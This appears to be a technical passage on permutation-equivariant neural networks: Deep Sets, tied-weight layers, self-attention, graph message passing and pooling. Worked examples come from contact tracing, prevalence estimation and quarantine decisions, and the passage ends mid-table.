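Equivariance severely restricts a function. Suppose the only feature is whether a contact has a fever. Four contacts then give 16 possible tables. An unrestricted function can give each contact a different output in each table, so it has 64 free values. An equivariant function has only eight, because g depends on whether the contact has a fever and on how many of the other three do (0 to 3). With ten contacts, an unrestricted function has 10,240 free values and an equivariant one has 20.

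One could build g by running a Deep Sets network on the other members, once for each contact. For 40 contacts that takes 40 × 39 = 1,560 encodings. But the sum over the others is the sum over everybody minus the member's own code, so a network can compute one total and give every row a copy:

output for member i = ρ(xᵢ, φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

This takes 40 encodings and one sum.

### The tied-weight layer

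The simplest layer of this kind applies a linear map followed by an activation function σ. It computes σ(Θx), where Θ is a square weight matrix with one row and one column per member. Equivariance requires ΘP = PΘ for every permutation matrix P, or equivalently Θ = PΘPᵀ, so reordering the rows and columns of Θ in the same way must leave it unchanged.

Swapping members k and l moves the diagonal entry Θₖₖ to the place of Θₗₗ, so all diagonal entries are equal. For two entries off the diagonal, (i, j) and (k, l), some permutation sends i to k and j to l, so all off-diagonal entries are equal too. What remains is

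Θ = λI + γ11ᵀ,

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 11ᵀ is the table full of ones. A layer for M members has two weights instead of M², or 2 instead of 1,600 for 40 contacts. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* and Zaheer and colleagues both prove that no other weights work. The proof in the former assumes an invertible activation function, but the result also holds for the one that replaces negative totals with zero, since two different weighted sums still give different results on some input.

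With λ = 1 and γ = −0.25, each diagonal entry is 0.75 and the layer computes

```
|  0.75  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25 |   | 0.6 |   |  0.325 |   Ana
| -0.25   0.75  -0.25  -0.25 | · | 0.1 | = | -0.175 |   Ben
| -0.25  -0.25   0.75  -0.25 |   | 0.3 |   |  0.025 |   Cleo
| -0.25  -0.25  -0.25   0.75 |   | 0.1 |   | -0.175 |   Dan
```

before the activation. These are the deviations from the group mean of 0.275. The weight −0.25 gives the deviation only in a group of four. With a fifth contact at 0.4, the total is 1.5 and the layer subtracts 0.375 from everyone, although the mean is 0.3. Replacing the sum with the mean, and γ with −1, gives the deviation for a group of any size.

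With several features per member, λ and γ become tables of weights, Λ and Γ:

Y = σ(XΛ + 11ᵀXΓ).

Λ combines a member's own features, and Γ combines each feature's total over the whole group. A layer that takes 10 features for each of 40 contacts and returns 64 has 2 × 10 × 64 = 1,280 weights, where a fully connected layer has 1,024,000. Γ can carry information from one feature to another. For example, it might add 0.1 to every contact's risk score for each fever in the cluster. If only Ben and Dan have a fever, Ana's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

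Stacking layers helps only if there is an activation function between them. Without one, two tied-weight layers multiply out to a single layer of the same form. Subtracting the mean twice, for example, is the same as subtracting it once. With an activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the first layer gives (0.325, 0, 0.025, 0), which keeps only the contacts above average. A second layer with the same weights subtracts the new mean, 0.0875, from each value, and after the activation only Ana, who was far above average, is left, at 0.2375.

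A variant replaces the sum with the maximum. With weights 1 and −1 it gives (0, −0.5, −0.3, −0.5), which is each contact's probability minus the highest probability. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* reports that this variant does better in some applications.

The same paper tested equivariant layers on sets of 16 photographs of faces. Fifteen of the faces shared two attributes that the remaining one lacked, and the network had to find the odd one out without being given the attributes. With three equivariant layers, it succeeded on 75% of the test sets. A comparison network, which pooled the images and then used fully connected layers, scored 6.3%, which is chance. It could not have done better, because pooling discards the order of the images, so its 16 outputs were the same wherever the odd face was placed. The result confirms that an invariant network cannot do an equivariant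 task, but it does not show how a flexible network with neither property would compare.

### What such networks can and cannot approximate

Zaheer and colleagues proved that Deep Sets can represent invariant functions, but gave no such proof for stacks of equivariant layers. Segol and Lipman (2019) gave one in *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks*. They call a network equivariant universal if, for a fixed number of set members, it can approximate every continuous equivariant function to any desired accuracy on all inputs with entries between 0 and 1.

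PointNet without its final maximum, which processes each row separately with shared weights, fails this test. It corresponds to the tied-weight layer with γ = 0. The counterexample is a function that gives every member the sum of the group. If all four contacts have the value 0, Ben's correct output is 0, and if Ana's value changes to 1, Ben's correct output becomes 1. This network computes Ben's output from his own value alone, which is 0 in both cases, so it returns the same number each time and is off by at least ½ in one of them.

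A single extra layer repairs this. It is the linear transmission layer, which gives each row a copy of the column sums (or means). Segol and Lipman call the result PointNetST and prove that it is equivariant universal in four steps:

1. A polynomial can approximate any continuous function on this range. Averaging the polynomial over all n! orderings makes it equivariant without increasing the error.
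2. By the general form above, the output for member i is a polynomial in xᵢ whose coefficients ignore the order of the other members.
3. Power sums of the other members can express those coefficients, and each of these equals the power sum of the whole group minus member i's own power.
4. The output is therefore a polynomial in xᵢ and the group's power sums. One network computes the powers of each row, the transmission layer adds them up, and a second network computes the polynomial for each row.

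Take three contacts with independent probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and suppose the task is to find, for each one, the probability that both of the others are infected. With s the sum and q the sum of squares, the answer for a contact with probability x is

(s² − q)/2 − s·x + x².

Here s = 1 and q = 0.46, so Ana's result is 0.27 − 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.03, which is 0.1 × 0.3. The same formula, with the same totals s and q, gives 0.18 for the contact with probability 0.1 and 0.06 for the contact with probability 0.3.

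Deep Sets with tied-weight layers is then universal as well, because setting γ to zero in all layers but one turns it into PointNetST.

Segol and Lipman extend the result to PointNetSeg, a common network for labelling the points of a laser scan, which takes the maximum over all encoded rows and attaches it to each row. The extension fails when rows repeat. Suppose one of three contacts has a fever in one cluster and two of three in another, so the inputs are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The maximum over the encoded rows is the same for both clusters because the same two values occur, so a contact without a fever gets the same output in both, although the number of fevers differs. The proof relies on an earlier theorem about maximum pooling that covers only functions that ignore repeats. The tied-weight layer with a maximum has the same weakness.

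The proof also gives a width that is always enough, which is l + k + (n + k)!/(n! k!) for n members with k features and l outputs each. For 40 contacts with ten features, this is about 10.3 billion, as it is for Deep Sets with every product of features. A shorter code that still identifies the whole group, such as the codes of about 800 numbers in the previous section, would work equally well for the transmission layer if that section's bounds hold for all inputs.

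In Segol and Lipman's experiments, networks far narrower than the theoretical bound were enough. One task was a knapsack problem with 50 items, each with a value and three costs. The network had to choose a subset that stayed within three budgets and came within 10% of the best possible value. The bound for this task is a width of about 316,000, but they tested widths of only 5 to 100. Deep Sets, PointNetST and PointNetSeg reached similar accuracy there and on two regression tasks, while PointNet was consistently worse. PointNet's lower accuracy fits the theory, since whether an item belongs in the knapsack depends on the other items. A fully connected network with the same number of weights did much worse than the equivariant networks on new data.

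*Sumformer* (2023) studies the same combination of each member's own features and one total, and uses it to prove that several forms of attention that need less computation than standard attention are universal. In one version of the proof, the total is a single number, but the number of layers grows exponentially with the number of members and features. As with the codes for Deep Sets, a shorter total requires a more complex decoder.

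### Self-attention

The tied-weight layer counts every other member equally, whereas self-attention lets the weights depend on the features. The layer multiplies each member's row by three learned weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The score of member j for member i is the dot product of i's query and j's key. As in attention-based pooling, softmax turns the scores for member i into weights, and the output for i is the weighted sum of all the values.

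In symbols, the scores are S = (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ, the weights are A = softmax(S), taken row by row, and the output is AXW_V. To see what reordering does, replace X with PX. The scores become PSPᵀ, since each score belongs to a pair and moves with it. Softmax only rescales within rows, so the weights become PAPᵀ. The output is then

(PAPᵀ)(PXW_V) = P(AXW_V),

because PᵀP = I. This is the old output in the new order. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, give this proof for the Transformer, the network behind today's language models, which alternates self-attention with layers that process each row separately. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) carries it through all the layers by induction.

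For the four contacts, let the score of a pair be ten times the product of their probabilities, and let each contact's value be its probability. Ana's scores are 3.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6, her weights are 0.79, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.04, and her output is 0.52. The outputs for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are (0.52, 0.32, 0.41, 0.32). If the contacts are reordered as Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben, the outputs become (0.41, 0.52, 0.32, 0.32). Ben and Dan have equal outputs in both orders.

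Lee and colleagues reduce the computation attention needs by passing information through a few learned vectors. Their version is also equivariant, because each member combines its own features with a common summary that does not depend on the members' order.

Yun and colleagues also proved that Transformers without positional encodings can approximate every continuous equivariant function that is zero outside a bounded region. Their proof first gives each member a number that identifies both the member and the whole collection, and then maps that number to the required output. The layers can be very narrow, whatever the number of members, but the construction needs about δ⁻ᵈ attention layers if it rounds each of d features to steps of δ. For ten features and steps of 0.1, that is ten billion layers. The guarantee covers the average error over all inputs, so the network may be far off on a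 small share of them, whereas Segol and Lipman's guarantee holds at every input.

### How positional encodings and masks end equivariance

The meaning of a sentence depends on its word order, so language models add a positional encoding, a set of numbers that depends on the row. Suppose the encoding adds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the four rows. In the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan, the attention layer receives (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), and Ana's output is 0.52. In the order Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben, it receives (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.4), and Ana's output is 0.63. The layer itself is still equivariant, but Ana's input now depends on her row, and so does her output. Ben and Dan also no longer have equal inputs.

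Yun and colleagues showed that Transformers with trainable positional encodings can approximate any continuous function from lists to lists on a bounded range of inputs, whether or not the function is equivariant. This is a drawback for a health office, because the network can fit patterns in the order of data entry.

Removing the positional encoding does not always restore equivariance. Most language models also use a causal mask, which lets each row attend only to itself and to earlier rows, so that the model can learn to predict the next word without access to it. Take the simplest attention, with equal weights for all the rows that the mask allows. Each output is then a running average:

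| Order of rows | Outputs with a causal mask | Ana's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | 0.60, 0.35, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben | 0.30, 0.45, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.45 |

*Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves in general that masked self-attention is not permutation equivariant. The mask also lets a network compute each row's position. For example, if the first row holds a start marker with the value 1 and all the others hold 0, averaging row n with the rows before it gives 1/n.

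Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal language models without positional encodings and found them competitive with standard models. They also recovered approximate positions from the models' inner layers, and they suggest that the causal mask lets the model infer how many words precede each word. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points out that this could not have worked without the mask, because unmasked attention is permutation equivariant.

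A model learns order more slowly from the mask than from an explicit encoding. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), the vectors for different words are nearly alike when training starts, so each row attends almost equally to all earlier ones, and training changes this only slowly. Because the mask still provides order, anyone who adapts a language model to unordered data must remove both the mask and the encoding.

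Some inputs combine ordered and unordered data. In a multiple-choice question, the order of the words within each option matters, but the order of the options doesn't. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) adapts existing language models to such inputs. It numbers the words of every option from the same starting position, so the numbers don't put the options in any order, and it lets the words of the prompt attend in both directions.

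Numbering alone is not enough, because "Ana is ill" and "Ben is well" would give the same words at the same positions as "Ana is well" and "Ben is ill", so the model could not tell who is ill. Egressy and Stühmer therefore add a mask that stops words in one option from attending to words in another. With both changes, attention is equivariant to reordering whole options, and the model's answer is invariant. The mask also lets options affect each other only through the rest of the text.

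On a computer, equivariance holds only approximately, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different rounding errors. Egressy and Stühmer run their models at higher numerical precision for this reason.

### Contacts linked in a graph

So far, each member's output has depended on all the others either as a single group or weighted by their features alone. But infections travel along particular contacts, which a graph records as links between members. Reordering the members turns the table of links A into PAPᵀ, as with the table of shared homes.

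The usual networks for graphs work by message passing. In each layer, a function M computes a message for every link from the features of the two people (and of the link, if it has any). Each person adds up the messages from their neighbours, and a function U combines the total with the person's own features:

mᵢ = sum of M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) over the neighbours j of i

new hᵢ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ holds the current features of person i, and eᵢⱼ holds the features of the link between persons i and j. M and U are the same for every person, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so the layer is equivariant.

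Suppose Ana and Cleo share a home and Cleo and Dan share an office. Let each message be half the neighbour's score, and let U add the total to the person's own score.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After one layer | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| After two layers | 1.075 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.575 |

Ben and Dan start with the same score but end with different ones because Dan has a link and Ben has none. Equivariance on a graph forces two people's outputs to be equal exactly when some renumbering of everyone puts one in the other's place and leaves every feature and link unchanged. Information travels one link per layer. Dan's score of 0.25 after one layer does not depend on Ana's starting score, but his score of 0.575 after two layers does. If Ana had started at 0, his score after two layers would be 0.425.

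The layers for sets are special cases of message passing. With no links, no element receives a message, and message passing becomes PointNet. If every element is linked to every other and each message is the sender's value times a fixed weight, it becomes the tied-weight layer. Self-attention also links all the elements, but its message weights depend on the features.

Message passing cannot distinguish some graphs with different structures. For example, six people with identical features and two contacts each could form two separate groups of three or one ring of six. Every person in either arrangement receives the same two messages in each layer and therefore gets the same output. Yet an infection that starts with one person can reach only two others in a group of three, but five in the ring.

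### Linear layers on tables of pairs

Another approach keeps an n × n table with one entry for every pair of people and uses only equivariant linear layers on it. An unrestricted linear layer between two such tables has n⁴ weights, or 2.56 million for 40 people. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* that an equivariant one has only 15 free weights.

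The argument for layers on pairs generalises the one for the tied-weight layer. In the tied-weight layer, a weight leads from member j to member i, and renumbering preserves only whether i and j are the same, so there are two distinct weights. In a layer on pairs, a weight leads from the input pair (i, j) to the output pair (k, l). Two weights must be equal exactly when some renumbering turns the four indices (i, j, k, l) of one into those of the other, which happens when the same indices equal each other in both.

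Four positions can coincide or differ in 15 ways. All four may be the same person (1 way), three may be the same (4 ways), they may form two pairs (3 ways), only two may be the same (6 ways), or all may differ (1 way). The number of ways to divide k things into groups is called the k-th Bell number, and 15 is the fourth. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the count does not depend on the size of the graph, although with fewer than four people some patterns cannot occur. The same 15 weights therefore define a layer for graphs of any size.

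Maron and colleagues list 15 operations that generate all these layers. Suppose the table records who named whom as a contact, with a row for each person who named others:

| Operation | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Keep the table, or exchange its rows and columns | 2 |
| Keep only the diagonal | 1 |
| Write each row's sum along the rows, the columns or the diagonal | 3 |
| Write each column's sum along the rows, the columns or the diagonal | 3 |
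| Write the sum of all entries everywhere, or on the diagonal | 2 |
| Write the sum of the diagonal everywhere, or on the diagonal | 2 |
| Copy the diagonal entries along the rows or the columns | 2 |

A person's row sum is the number of people they named, and their column sum is the number of times others named them. If every link runs both ways, as with shared homes, the two sums are equal and 11 operations remain. If the diagonal is also empty, only six remain.

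For an invariant output, the count is two, namely the sum of the diagonal and the sum of everything else.

An earlier design by Hartford and colleagues has only four operations, because it allows rows and columns to be reordered independently. That suits a table of customers and films, but not one whose rows and columns represent the same people. Maron and colleagues trained both kinds of network on random 40 × 40 tables. On the task of summing the diagonal, the squared error was above 300 with four operations, barely better than always guessing the average, and at most 0.005 with all 15. The network with 15 operations also did well on several other tasks, though not the diagonal sum, when tested on tables of size 30 and 50, which were not used in training.

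The advantage was smaller on real data. Across eight standard collections of graphs, the network with all 15 operations matched the best methods on the three from social networks and did slightly worse on the five from biology. Leaving out some of the possible linear operations is evidently not the main thing that limits accuracy on these graphs.

Maron and colleagues also proved that their network can approximate any message-passing network. It copies each person's features along the rows and columns of the table, so that every entry holds the features of both people. It then computes a message in every entry, sets the messages of unlinked pairs to zero, and adds up each row. This takes more memory than message passing. For 1,000 people with ten contacts each, message passing computes 10,000 messages per layer, while the table has a million entries.

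Networks that use a table of pairs still have the blind spot. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks with all the linear layers on tables of k-tuples distinguish graphs exactly as well as the classical k-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test. For pairs, this test is no stronger than repeatedly labelling each person by their neighbours' labels, which cannot distinguish two groups of three from a ring of six. Triples can distinguish them, but a table of triples for 40 people has 64,000 entries, and there are 203 independent linear layers on it (the sixth Bell number), compared with 15 for pairs.

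## Predictions about a whole population

Some tasks need one number for a whole group, such as how many people an outbreak will reach or what share of them is infected. The number may also describe a larger population from which the group was sampled. For example, a health office may test 400 residents to estimate the prevalence of a disease in a city, meaning the share of its people who are infected at a given time. In some medical tasks, the members of the group are not people. *Advances in Set Function Learning* lists the task of predicting a patient's clinical outcome from a set of cells.

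All these outputs are permutation invariant, so a Deep Sets network or a related architecture suits them. Several pooling operations are invariant, though, and a poor choice can prevent the network from producing the right answer.

### Learning a statistic from samples

Zaheer and colleagues tried Deep Sets on such tasks in 2017, using sets of 300 to 500 points from a Gaussian distribution. The network had to predict either the distribution's entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is, or the mutual information between variables, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In one of the four tasks, each point had 32 coordinates, and the first 16 correlated with the last 16 with a strength α that differed from set to set. The mutual information between the halves is then −8 log(1 − α²), or about 2.3 when α is 0.5. The network had to learn this from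 examples, with no built-in assumption that the data were Gaussian.

The competing method was a support distribution machine, a kernel method that is also invariant. It scores the similarity of two sets by averaging over all pairs of points, one from each set, and predicts a new set's value from the values of similar training sets. It had lower error than Deep Sets when there were few training sets. But fitting it means inverting a table with a row and a column for every training set, which became impractical beyond 16,384 sets. Deep Sets could use more, and on the high-dimensional tasks it reached much lower errors. That advantage depends on having many training sets, which are easy to simulate but hard to collect from real outbreaks.

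Each of the four tasks involved a single family of distributions. Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, instead trained one network to estimate mutual information for many families, using 625,000 sample sets of 10 to 500 points. The network builds on the Set Transformer. Its squared error was about a tenth of that of KSG, a standard method based on distances between neighbouring points, when the test distributions came from families in the training data, and about a fifth when they didn't. On unfamiliar families, its error was about a third of that of a stronger competitor, the newer vector copula estimator, which failed on nearly half of the smallest samples.

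On families of distributions seen in training, the network's error fell from 3.1 for samples of up to 100 points to 0.28 for samples of 300 to 500. On other families, it stayed between 7 and 9 even with larger samples.

### Sum, mean or maximum

Suppose that tests show Ana and Cleo to be infected and Ben and Dan to be healthy. With 1 for infected and 0 for healthy, the three common forms of pooling give:

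| Group | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four contacts | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same group duplicated | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The four contacts and four healthy people | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Four healthy people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is the number of cases, the mean is the prevalence, and the maximum shows whether there are any cases. However the encoder is trained, duplicating a group does not change the mean or maximum of its codes, so a network that pools in either way must give the same answer for the four contacts and for the duplicated group. It cannot learn whether to reserve two isolation rooms or four. If the test result is the only feature, a maximum cannot give the prevalence either, because it ignores repeats.

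Sum pooling loses less information than mean pooling. If the encoder includes a 1 in every member's vector, the sum contains both the size of the group and the number of cases, and the decoder can divide the number of cases by the size to get the proportion. A network with mean pooling can recover the number of cases if it receives the group's size as an extra input.

The maximum can be used to determine whether anyone is infected only when the inputs show who is infected. With the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.6 both for the four contacts and for the duplicated group. The probability of at least one infection, which requires a sum of logarithms, rises from 0.77 to 0.95 when the group is duplicated.

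### When the population size changes

Deep Sets can process a group of any size, but if the size differs from those in training, its decoder may receive totals unlike any it was trained on. In *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations*, Soelch, Akhundov and colleagues (2019) found that Deep Sets networks were highly sensitive to the choice of pooling, and that trainable pooling worked better on unfamiliar set sizes.

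Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, reran the four Gaussian tasks with training sets of 500 points and test sets of up to 4,500. At 500 points, networks with sum, mean and maximum pooling made similar predictions. At 4,500, the sum-pooling network's outputs were far too large, because its totals were about nine times those in training. Mean pooling did best. The entropy of a distribution does not depend on the sample size, and the mean of a larger sample is a more precise estimate of the same quantity.

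On another task, the network had to find the largest distance of any point from the origin. Training used sets of 20 points, and testing used sets of up to 200. The maximum worked best, followed by the mean and then the sum.

Levin and colleagues explain such results by asking which changes of size should leave the target unchanged. Duplicating everyone leaves the prevalence unchanged, which suits a mean. Adding empty rows leaves the number of cases unchanged, which suits a sum if the encoder turns an empty row into zeros. A sum can therefore work well far beyond the training sizes when the target is a total. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most 10 digits and tested them on as many as 100. Deep Sets did much better than recurrent networks, which read the digits in sequence. Small errors still accumulate as the set grows. With images of digits, a 1% chance of misreading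 each image gives a 40% chance of at least one mistake among 50, close to the failure rate Zaheer and colleagues observed.

A real population grows by adding new people rather than copies of existing ones, and this affects the maximum most. At a prevalence of 2%, the chance that a random group contains at least one case is 8% for 4 people, 55% for 40 and almost 100% for 400. A network that learned on groups of 40 to treat a single case as a sign of high prevalence would predict it for nearly every group of 400.

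Matching the pooling to the target may still not be enough. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, assume that one rule holds at every size and ask how many training groups of a single size are needed to learn it for all larger sizes. The answer depends on how quickly the influence of complicated interactions among members fades. If it fades slowly, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of groups n, but the error across all sizes falls only as a power of log n, and no method can avoid this in the worst case. If the error is proportional to 1/log n, for example, halving it means squaring n, from 1,000 groups to a million. If the influence fades exponentially and fast enough, this slowdown disappears.

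### Prevalence from test records

The share of positive tests is a mean over unordered records, and health authorities often use it to estimate prevalence. This estimate can be badly wrong when the people who take a test differ from those who don't. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence Under Repeated Testing* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with data from Ohio State University, which required weekly COVID-19 tests in autumn 2020 and isolated students who tested positive.

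In their example, 5 of 15 people are infectious. Everyone takes one test on a random weekday, and anyone who tests positive leaves the group. Each day three people take the test and one tests positive, so the positive rate is always one third. But the prevalence among those who remain falls from 5 in 15 on Monday to 1 in 11 on Friday. By Friday only three people have not been tested, so the last undetected infection must be among them.

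The remedy is to weight each negative result by one over the probability that a healthy person takes a test that day. Here the probability is one fifth, so two negative results represent ten healthy people. Subtracting ten from the number of people still in the group gives the correct counts of 5 infectious people on Monday and 1 on Friday. The estimate of the healthy population is a sum with one term per record, so it has the Deep Sets form with a latent dimension of one. Unlike the plain mean, it uses each person's chance of taking a test. That chance differs between people when symptoms or contact tracing also lead them to take tests. Lee, Yang and colleagues estimate it from the testing process without having to model transmission.

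### Transmission rates from the outcome of an outbreak

After an outbreak, investigators often know who was infected but not when. Kypraios (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data*, trains a network to estimate from such data how fast the disease spread. A simulator draws a transmission rate at random, runs an outbreak and records how many of N people it infected. The network learns to return a probability distribution over possible rates given that number. It was trained on a million simulated outbreaks for each of five values of N between 100 and 2,000.

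The network's inputs are the proportion infected, which is a mean, and the population size, which is a count. The estimated rate depended almost entirely on the proportion, while the uncertainty shrank as the population grew. Given only the proportion, the network would have to estimate the same uncertainty for 30 infections among 120 people as for 300 among 1,200.

Kypraios applied it to a smallpox outbreak in Abakaliki, with 30 cases in a community of 120. The result closely matched a reference distribution obtained by keeping only simulations with exactly 30 cases, although 120 was not one of the population sizes used in training. Every new size tested lay between two training sizes, so the experiments don't show how the network would perform in a much larger population.

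The proportion of people infected is not enough when transmission is stronger at home. In ten households of two, ten infections could mean one case in every household, which suggests little spread at home, or two cases in each of five households, which suggests easy spread. Kypraios therefore treats each household, rather than each person, as a member of the set. For each household size, the input lists the proportions of households with no cases, one case, two cases and so on. This is mean pooling with an encoder fixed by hand, so the order of the households has no effect.

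Two influenza outbreaks in Seattle provided real data. In 1978–79, influenza A infected 97 of 177 people in 93 households, and in 1975–76, influenza B infected 56 of 259 people in 87 households. For influenza A, the estimated probability of escaping infection was 0.54 from the wider population and 0.70 from one infected housemate. For influenza B, the estimates were 0.83 and 0.86. All four estimates are within 0.015 of those from an earlier analysis by Neal that did not use a neural network.

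### Daily case counts

The order of daily case counts matters. The counts 1, 2, 4, 8 describe a growing outbreak and 8, 4, 2, 1 describe one that is dying out, but both series have the same sum, mean and maximum. An invariant network that receives only the counts has to make the same forecast for both. Including the date in each record avoids this problem, because the dates preserve the sequence of events whatever order the records are in.

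*Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* (Mao and Deardon, 2026) compares the two kinds of input on simulated outbreaks among 500 people. One network takes the daily count of new infections and detects patterns spanning a few days, so it is sensitive to the order of the days. The other takes one record per person, with location, infection status and time of infection. It passes messages between near neighbours and then averages over everyone, so it is invariant to the order of the records. Both were trained on 20,000 outbreaks, and the table gives their average errors on 1,000 new ones.

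| Quantity to estimate | Daily counts | Individual records |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of transmission | 0.675 | 0.343 |
| How fast transmission weakens with distance | 0.403 | 0.141 |
| Rate at which people stop being infectious | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| Share of infections reported | 0.036 | 0.035 |

The individual records helped most with distance, which the daily counts leave out. The counts did slightly better on how long people stay infectious, although the records also include the times of infection. Keeping time as a feature preserves the information, but the network still has to learn to extract it.

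Mao and Deardon also applied both networks to the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak on 1,177 farms in Cumbria. Both networks came close to the reference estimate that each infectious farm infected 1.87 others on average. The network with individual records gave a narrower range for the effect of distance, but its estimate differed from the reference. A difference that large occurred in only 1 of 50 simulated outbreaks, which suggests that the real outbreak had features that the simulator lacked.

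### Who is infected

An invariant output cannot show which people are infected, so an office that applied its threshold of one in six to a prevalence of 0.5 would quarantine all four contacts. A group-level estimate helps to distinguish members of the group only when combined with data on each member. Mao and Deardon, for example, calculate each farm's risk from the estimated transmission rates and the farm's distance from infectious farms.

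## A decision for each person: testing and quarantine

Information about the rest of a group can improve the estimate for each member, as it does for the red-shifts of galaxies. A galaxy's red-shift, the stretching of its light towards longer wavelengths, indicates its distance. Astronomers can measure it accurately from a full spectrum, but they have spectra for only some galaxies and must estimate the red-shifts of the rest from brightness in a few colour bands. Zaheer and colleagues trained a network of four equivariant layers on a catalogue of 26,111 galaxy clusters, with roughly 20 to 300 galaxies in each and 17 features per galaxy. On clusters not used in training, its average relative error was 0.023, compared with 0.026 for a fully connected network with as many weights that received one galaxy at a time.

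Both networks are equivariant, because if a network applies the same weights to each row separately, reordering the rows reorders its outputs in the same way. The comparison therefore measures how much the other galaxies help, not how much equivariance helps. Some of the gain may also come from extra data, because the single-galaxy network could learn only from galaxies with a spectrum, while the network that processed whole clusters also used the galaxies without one.

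A health office has a similar task when it must choose an action for every contact of an infected person. Here, though, actions have costs, and some, such as tests, change what the office knows the next day.

### Why the policy must be equivariant

A policy is a rule that turns what the office observes into actions. Suppose that each day the office chooses one of four actions for each contact: do nothing, quarantine, test, or test and quarantine only if the result is positive. Ten contacts then allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint actions, and 40 contacts allow about 10²⁴, which is too many for any network to have an output for each.

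The symmetry of the problem helps. Let V(X, u) be the expected result of applying the list of actions u to the contacts in table X. If the result is a sum over contacts, and row numbers have no effect on the disease, then V(PX, Pu) = V(X, u) for every reordering P. Now let u be the best list for X. If some list w did better than Pu on the reordered table PX, then undoing the reordering would turn w into a list that did better than u on X, which is impossible. The best actions for the reordered table are therefore the old best actions in the new order. (Two contacts with identical records can make several lists equally good, and then the office needs some way to choose.)

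An equivariant policy can use one scoring rule for every contact. The rule takes a contact's own features and a description of the rest of the cluster, and returns a score for each of the four actions. Ten contacts need only 40 scores, and 40 contacts need 160.

However, equivariance alone does not reduce a million to 40. The best action for Ana might depend on what the office does with Ben, and a policy that allowed for this would still have to compare joint actions. Choosing each contact's action from that contact's own scores requires a further assumption, which holds exactly for quarantine in the model that follows but only approximately for tests.

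### When to quarantine

In Peng and colleagues' model, the office loses one point for each day an infectious contact is not in quarantine, and *a* points for each day a non-infectious contact is in quarantine. With *a* = 0.2, the office accepts up to five needless days of quarantine to isolate an infectious person for one more day.

Let p be the probability that a contact is infectious today, given everything observed in the cluster. Quarantining the contact costs *a*(1 − p) on average, and not doing so costs p. Quarantine is better if

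p > *a*(1 − p), which is the same as p > *a* / (1 + *a*).

For *a* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or one in six, which is the threshold the health office applied to its four contacts. The costs are:

| Contact | Probability | Expected cost in quarantine | Expected cost outside | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.60 | quarantine |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | none |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.30 | quarantine |
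| Dan | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | none |

With *a* = 0.1 the threshold falls to one in eleven, and all four stay at home. Peng and colleagues point out that the right weight may differ between clusters. In a nursing home, for example, it might be lower because the contacts could infect people at high risk.

If a quarantine costs c to run and succeeds with probability β, the threshold rises to (*a*β + c) / ((1 + *a*)β). For *a* = 0.2, β = 0.8 and c = 0.1, this is 0.27. Cleo is only just above it, so she still stays at home.

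The rule treats every contact and every day separately because, in this model, the original case has already determined who falls ill and when. Quarantining Ana today doesn't change whether she or anyone else is infected. If Ana could infect Cleo over dinner, the decision about Ana would have to account for Cleo's risk, and the derivation would no longer hold.

The other contacts still matter, because p depends on them. In the simulator, a contact usually has a 3% chance of infection, but 10.9% of original cases are highly infectious, and their contacts have 24.4 times that chance, or about 73%. Before any observation, Ana's chance of infection is 0.891 × 0.03 + 0.109 × 0.73, or about 11%. If the office then learns for certain that one other contact was infected, the probability that the original case was highly infectious rises from 11% to 75%, and Ana's own chance rises to 56%. If it learns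 instead that ten other contacts were not infected, Ana's chance falls to 3%. Real observations are less conclusive, since 20% of infected contacts never show symptoms and some uninfected contacts do.

### What a test is worth

A test is useful only if its result could change a decision. In the simulator, a test detects 71% of infections and gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people. Suppose, for simplicity, that the result arrives at once and affects only today's decision about the person tested. With *a* = 0.2, the four contacts differ as follows:

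| Contact | Probability now | After a positive result | After a negative result | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
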